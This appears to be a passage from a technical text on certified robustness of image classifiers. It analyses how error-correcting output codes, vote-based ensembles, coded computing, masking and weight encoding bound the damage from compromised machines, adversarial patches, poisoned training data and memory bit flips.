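5. Compute a certificate on the same images, with the same norm and budget. A wide gap between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack leaves the claim open. If an attack changes a prediction that the certificate covers, either the certificate or the code that computes it is wrong. For a smoothed classifier, a very rare failure may also be the small error probability that its certificate allows.

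## Threats in which bit errors can be counted

An attacker who alters a photograph changes the input of every bit classifier at once, so the size of the change does not determine how many bits will be wrong. Other attackers may be limited to controlling a few machines, adding a few images to the training set, or flipping a few cells in a memory chip. If the builder designs the system so that each machine, image or cell affects only a few bits, this bounds the number of wrong bits, and the Hamming guarantee applies without a Lipschitz constant.

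### From corrupted units to wrong bits

Call anything the attacker can corrupt a unit, such as one machine or one training image. Suppose that a unit can make at most s bits wrong, and that all the bits are right when nobody attacks. Then

**hard decoding returns the true class against any attacker who corrupts at most floor(t/s) units.**

The proof is one line. Corrupting u units spoils at most us bits, and if u ≤ t/s, this is at most t, which the decoder corrects. The attacker may choose the units and coordinate their outputs. For the running example, with t = 3, the rule gives:

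| Bits per unit, s | Units tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 |

If e bits are already wrong on the clean input, with e ≤ t, only floor((t − e)/s) units remain. This makes the accuracy of the bit classifiers important. Suppose that each of the sixteen bits is wrong independently and that every unit holds one bit. The guarantee then covers the following shares of inputs:

| Accuracy of each bit | No attack | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units |
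|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.3% | 95.7% | 81.1% | 44.0% |
| 90% | 93.2% | 78.9% | 51.5% | 18.5% |
| 80% | 59.8% | 35.2% | 14.1% | 2.8% |

The rule is too cautious when units hold several bits, because it treats all of them as useful to the attacker. A rival can tie only if four of the eight bits that separate it from the true class are wrong. With four bits per machine, the builder can rule this out by choosing which bits share a machine:

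- columns 1, 2, 3 and 4;
- columns 5, 8, 9 and 13;
- columns 6, 10, 11 and 16;
- columns 7, 12, 14 and 15.

Each machine holds three columns whose product is + in every row, so any two codewords differ in none or two of them. No machine therefore holds more than three of the bits that separate any two classes, and the system survives the loss of any one machine. Putting columns 5 to 8 on one machine would remove this protection, because the first and fifth codewords differ in all four.

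A machine that returns nothing does half as much damage as one that returns a wrong bit. If f machines are silent, the decoder uses only the remaining positions, and any two codewords still differ in at least d − f of them. It can correct e wrong bits as long as 2e + f ≤ d − 1, so the running example can tolerate seven silent machines if the others return no wrong bits.

Soft decoding needs a limit on the scores, since a corrupted machine could otherwise output a score of a million. Clipping every score to between −1 and 1 provides that limit, but a corrupted score of size 1 can still outweigh smaller uncorrupted ones. If the uncorrupted scores have size 0.5, the running example tolerates two corrupted bits instead of three.

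### Compromised machines and sensors

In the simplest case, sixteen machines each run one bit classifier and send the result to a trusted decoder. Here s = 1, and an attacker who controls three machines cannot change the class. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who alters the image before the machines receive it.

With the same number of machines, however, a vote among complete classifiers can correct more errors than an output code. If each machine runs a ten-class classifier, the machines form a repetition code with ten possible symbols in each position. Any two codewords differ in all 16 positions, so d = 16 and t = 7. A vote can thus correct errors in almost half of the positions, whereas the Plotkin bound limits a binary code for ten classes to fewer than 28%. The output code is the better choice only if it has some other advantage, such as two-way questions being much easier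 to answer correctly than the ten-way question.

Another way to protect a group of machines is coded computing, which encodes their inputs. In Lagrange coded computing, the system fits a polynomial of degree K − 1 through K inputs and sends each of N workers its value at a different point. All the workers apply the same function. If it is a polynomial of degree D, the correct answers lie on a polynomial of degree (K − 1)D. Two different polynomials of that degree agree in at most (K − 1)D points, so the answers form a code with minimum distance N − (K − 1)D. With 16 workers, four inputs and D = 2, the distance is 10 and the system can correct wrong answers from up to four workers. But a network of ten layers that each square their inputs has degree 1,024 and would need more than 3,072 workers for the same four inputs.

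Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing*, replace exact recovery with an approximation that also works for other smooth functions. They fit a smooth curve through all the returned answers, which limits the influence of bad ones without identifying them. If at most q of N workers are bad and their answers stay within a fixed range, the worst-case mean squared error is of order (q/N)^(6/5). Cutting the share of bad workers to a tenth shrinks this bound by a factor of about 16. Because the bound is on numerical error, it guarantees the class only if the top class score leads the others by enough that the error cannot change which class ranks first.

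Unlike an attacker who controls a machine, one who controls a sensor can corrupt its readings in the training data as well as at test time. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, handle both kinds of corruption by giving each classifier its own set of input features, which it uses in training and at test time. One corrupted feature can then change at most one vote, and a feature corrupted at both stages counts only once.

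The certificate is half the vote gap, rounded down. Suppose that 16 classifiers cast 11 votes for ship, 3 for cat and 2 for dog. The gap is 8, and moving one vote from ship to cat reduces it by 2. After three such changes ship still leads by 8 to 6, and a fourth produces a tie. The certificate is therefore 4 if the system breaks ties in favour of ship, and 3 if it does not.

The vote gap corresponds to the code distance. When all N votes agree, the gap is N, which is the distance of the repetition code. Each wrong vote reduces the gap by 2 if it goes to the runner-up and by 1 if it goes to a class with few votes. An output code has the same kind of margin for each input. It is how much farther the output string is from the rival's codeword than from the predicted one. In the running example, this margin is 8 when every bit is right, and each changed bit reduces it by at most 2. The prediction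 is safe as long as the number of changed bits is less than half the margin, which can be checked without knowing the true class.

*Run-Off Election* (2023) obtains stronger certificates from the same classifiers by adding a second round, in which every classifier chooses between the two leading classes. In the example, the two classifiers that voted for dog would then also count for or against ship. Hammoudeh and Lowd also apply this rule to their feature-based ensemble.

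### Altered pixels and patches

The same partition protects against an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified the median image against changes to 13 pixels, compared with 10 for the best earlier method. Their method was also up to 3,000 times faster, and its guarantee is deterministic, whereas the earlier one held only with high probability.

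A patch attack changes every pixel in one small region, like a sticker on a road sign. Giving each classifier a contiguous piece of the image limits how many classifiers the patch can reach. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes defences of this kind, in which a base classifier labels each piece and the label with the most votes wins. If a patch touches at most s pieces, it cannot change the winning label when that label leads by more than 2s votes.

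In the running example, a builder could cut a 32 × 32 image into sixteen vertical strips, each two pixels wide, and assign one to each bit classifier. A patch five pixels wide touches at most three strips, so the code corrects the errors from one patch. But each bit classifier then has to separate, say, animals from vehicles using a sixteenth of the image. If the builder widens the strips to eight pixels and lets them overlap, each classifier sees four times as much, but one patch can affect six bits, more than the code is guaranteed to correct.

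Voting defences face the same trade-off. One of them, PatchGuard, could certify only 47.6% of the ImageNet images that it classified correctly.

Masking avoids most of this loss because the classifier uses the whole image except for the masked areas. The defence tries a set of masks, at least one of which covers the patch wherever it is. When a mask covers the patch, the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask. If the classifier gives the clean image its true label under every pair of masks, it therefore also gives the patched image that label under any pair that includes the covering mask. With any other first mask, the classifier cannot give a wrong label under every second mask, because one of the second masks covers the patch.

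Standard masking certifies clean images but cannot certify an image that already carries a successful adversarial patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show that such images can be certified by using up to four masks and different tests for clean and patched images. They report a certified accuracy of 35.1% on adversarially patched ImageNet images with a patch size of 16 pixels, where the leading earlier system certified none. Masking works without an output code.

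### Poisoned training data

A poisoning attacker adds, removes or alters training images. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k shares, trains a classifier on each and lets the classifiers vote. An inserted or deleted image affects one share and so at most one vote. Altering an image counts as a deletion and an insertion, which may fall in different shares and change two votes, so s = 2. The certificate is again half the vote gap, and it cannot exceed k/2.

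The same rule would apply to an output code whose bit classifiers each train on a separate share. In the running example, each bit classifier would train on 3,125 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the code would correct the effects of three inserted images or one altered image. As more insertions must be tolerated, the number of shares needed grows faster for a code than for a vote. To tolerate nine insertions, a unanimous vote needs 19 shares, but a ten-class code needs at least 35 by the Plotkin bound.

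Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results show that smaller shares make the classifiers worse. The median certificate is the number of changes the system provably survives on half of the test images.

| Threat | Shares | One classifier | Vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insertions and deletions | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| insertions and deletions | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
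| changed labels | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| changed labels | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| changed labels | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |

Going from 50 to 250 shares raises the largest possible certificate from 25 to 125, but the median falls from 9 to 5 because the classifiers disagree more often. The results for changed labels are much better because all the classifiers share a feature extractor, which learns from the whole training set without labels. Changing labels therefore cannot affect the extractor, but inserted images may corrupt it and affect every vote at once, so this version has no guarantee against insertions.

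Shared components can be easy to miss. Levine and Feizi built on existing training code and found that it normalized images with constants computed from the whole training set, even when training on a small part of it. One inserted image would have changed those constants for every classifier, so they computed separate constants for each share. They also assign each image to a share by a rule that depends only on that image, because otherwise one insertion could move other images between shares.

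A training image may also reach several classifiers by design. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, cut the data into smaller shares and give each share to several classifiers. They count exactly how much damage each share can do. A classifier that already votes for the rival cannot help the attacker further, and one that votes for a third class can narrow the vote gap by only 1. At the same clean accuracy, the method raised the proportion of certified images on CIFAR-10 by up to 3.9 percentage points. This finer count also works for an output code. For each unit and each rival, the builder counts only the bits that are still right and differ between the two codewords, as in the arrangement of columns on four machines.

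These methods assume that one bad training image is enough to change a vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead computes how many label changes each classifier withstands. Since the shares are disjoint, the numbers of label changes needed to flip different classifiers' votes add up, just as the L_1 sizes of changes to disjoint parts of an image do. With robust classifiers, a few large shares gave better guarantees than many small ones. The exact computation works only for sufficiently wide networks.

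A fundamentally better scheme may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that if its conjecture holds and the classifiers learn from as little data as any method can, voting over partitions comes within a constant factor of the best possible robustness.

### Coding the inputs of a neuron

*CodNN* (Raviv, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applies codes inside the network. Its neurons take inputs of +1 or −1, and output +1 if the weighted sum reaches a threshold and −1 otherwise. The paper adds redundant inputs to a neuron, with weights for them, and analyzes how many inputs an attacker can erase or flip without changing the neuron's output.

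Erasing an input moves it from ±1 to 0, a distance of 1, and flipping it moves it a distance of 2. The neuron's tolerance therefore depends on the L_1 distance from the encoded inputs to its decision boundary. If this distance exceeds r for every possible input, the neuron tolerates any combination in which the number of erasures plus twice the number of flips is at most r.

If a neuron's weights are all +1 or −1, adding a single input equal to the product of all the others raises the distance from 1 to 2, so the neuron tolerates any one erasure. Repeating the inputs would give the same protection but double their number.

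One extra input does not protect against a flip. Take a neuron that outputs the sign of x₁ + x₂ − x₃, with inputs 1, −1 and 1. The sum is −1, and an extra input of −1 brings it to −2. Erasing the first input leaves −3 and erasing any other leaves −1, so the output is still −1. But flipping the extra input raises the sum to 0, for which the neuron outputs +1.

The same extra input works for every neuron in a layer, so one additional gate per layer protects a whole network of this kind against one erasure in each neuron's inputs. But to protect the network's own input, someone must add the redundancy before the attacker acts. Raviv and colleagues imagine road signs that physically carry the extra input. If the camera instead computed it from a sign that already had a sticker on it, the extra input would match the altered image and could not correct it. Raviv and colleagues leave larger distances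 and other activation functions as open problems.

### Faults in stored weights

In a single network with sixteen outputs, a damaged weight in the last layer affects only one bit, so the running example tolerates three such faults. A damaged weight in an earlier layer can affect all sixteen bits, in which case the rule gives no guarantee. Attackers can choose which weights to damage. One technique, Rowhammer, flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. In attacks on a small CIFAR-10 network with 4-bit weights, an average of 15 flips reduced accuracy to about chance.

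*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) encodes the stored weights instead of the class outputs. It replaces each 4-bit weight with a codeword of 7, 8 or 9 bits, and each 8-bit weight with one of 12 to 14 bits. The codes have a minimum distance of 3 or 4, so the system detects any one or two bit flips in the same weight. To change a weight without being detected, an attacker has to turn one codeword into another.

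Velčický and colleagues assign distant codewords to weights that differ only in their sign bit, because 71% of the changes in their attacks on 4-bit networks hit that bit. With the codes, the attacks needed on average 6.6 to 7.6 times as many flips for 4-bit weights and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many for 8-bit weights. The codes take up 50% to 125% more memory. The defence also assumes that the attacker cannot tamper with the decoding program, and Velčický and colleagues justify this assumption by keeping the program in a different type of memory.

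Those factors are probably too high for an attacker who knows the code. Velčický and colleagues ran the attacks on unprotected networks and then calculated how many flips the same weight changes would take with the code. In the 7-bit code, changing a weight from −1 to 7 takes seven flips, but changing it from −1 to 6 takes only three and may do almost as much harm. The code's minimum distance guarantees only that each changed weight takes at least three flips.

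Zhang and colleagues put a code on the class outputs and study errors in the weights that produce them. Their guarantee bounds the size of the change in the output instead of counting bit errors. If the feature vector has length ‖a‖ and the weight errors form a matrix with spectral norm ε_W, the output moves by at most ‖a‖·ε_W. The prediction cannot change if this bound is less than the distance from the output to the nearest decoding boundary, which is 2.83 for an exact codeword of the running example.

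Random errors were tested by adding Gaussian noise to the output weights. Lengthening the code kept improving accuracy under the strongest noise even after accuracy without noise had levelled off. At the longer lengths tested, the coded system did better than the one-hot version on all four image datasets. This fits the earlier analysis of random errors.

The comparison does not show that redundancy itself is responsible. In the linear models that Zhang and colleagues analyse, multiplying the one-hot targets by √N enlarges the margins without changing the noise. By the rotation argument, this gives exactly the same tolerance as a Hadamard code. A code could still be useful in hardware whose memory cells hold only a limited range of values, because it spreads the signal over more weights instead of making each one larger.
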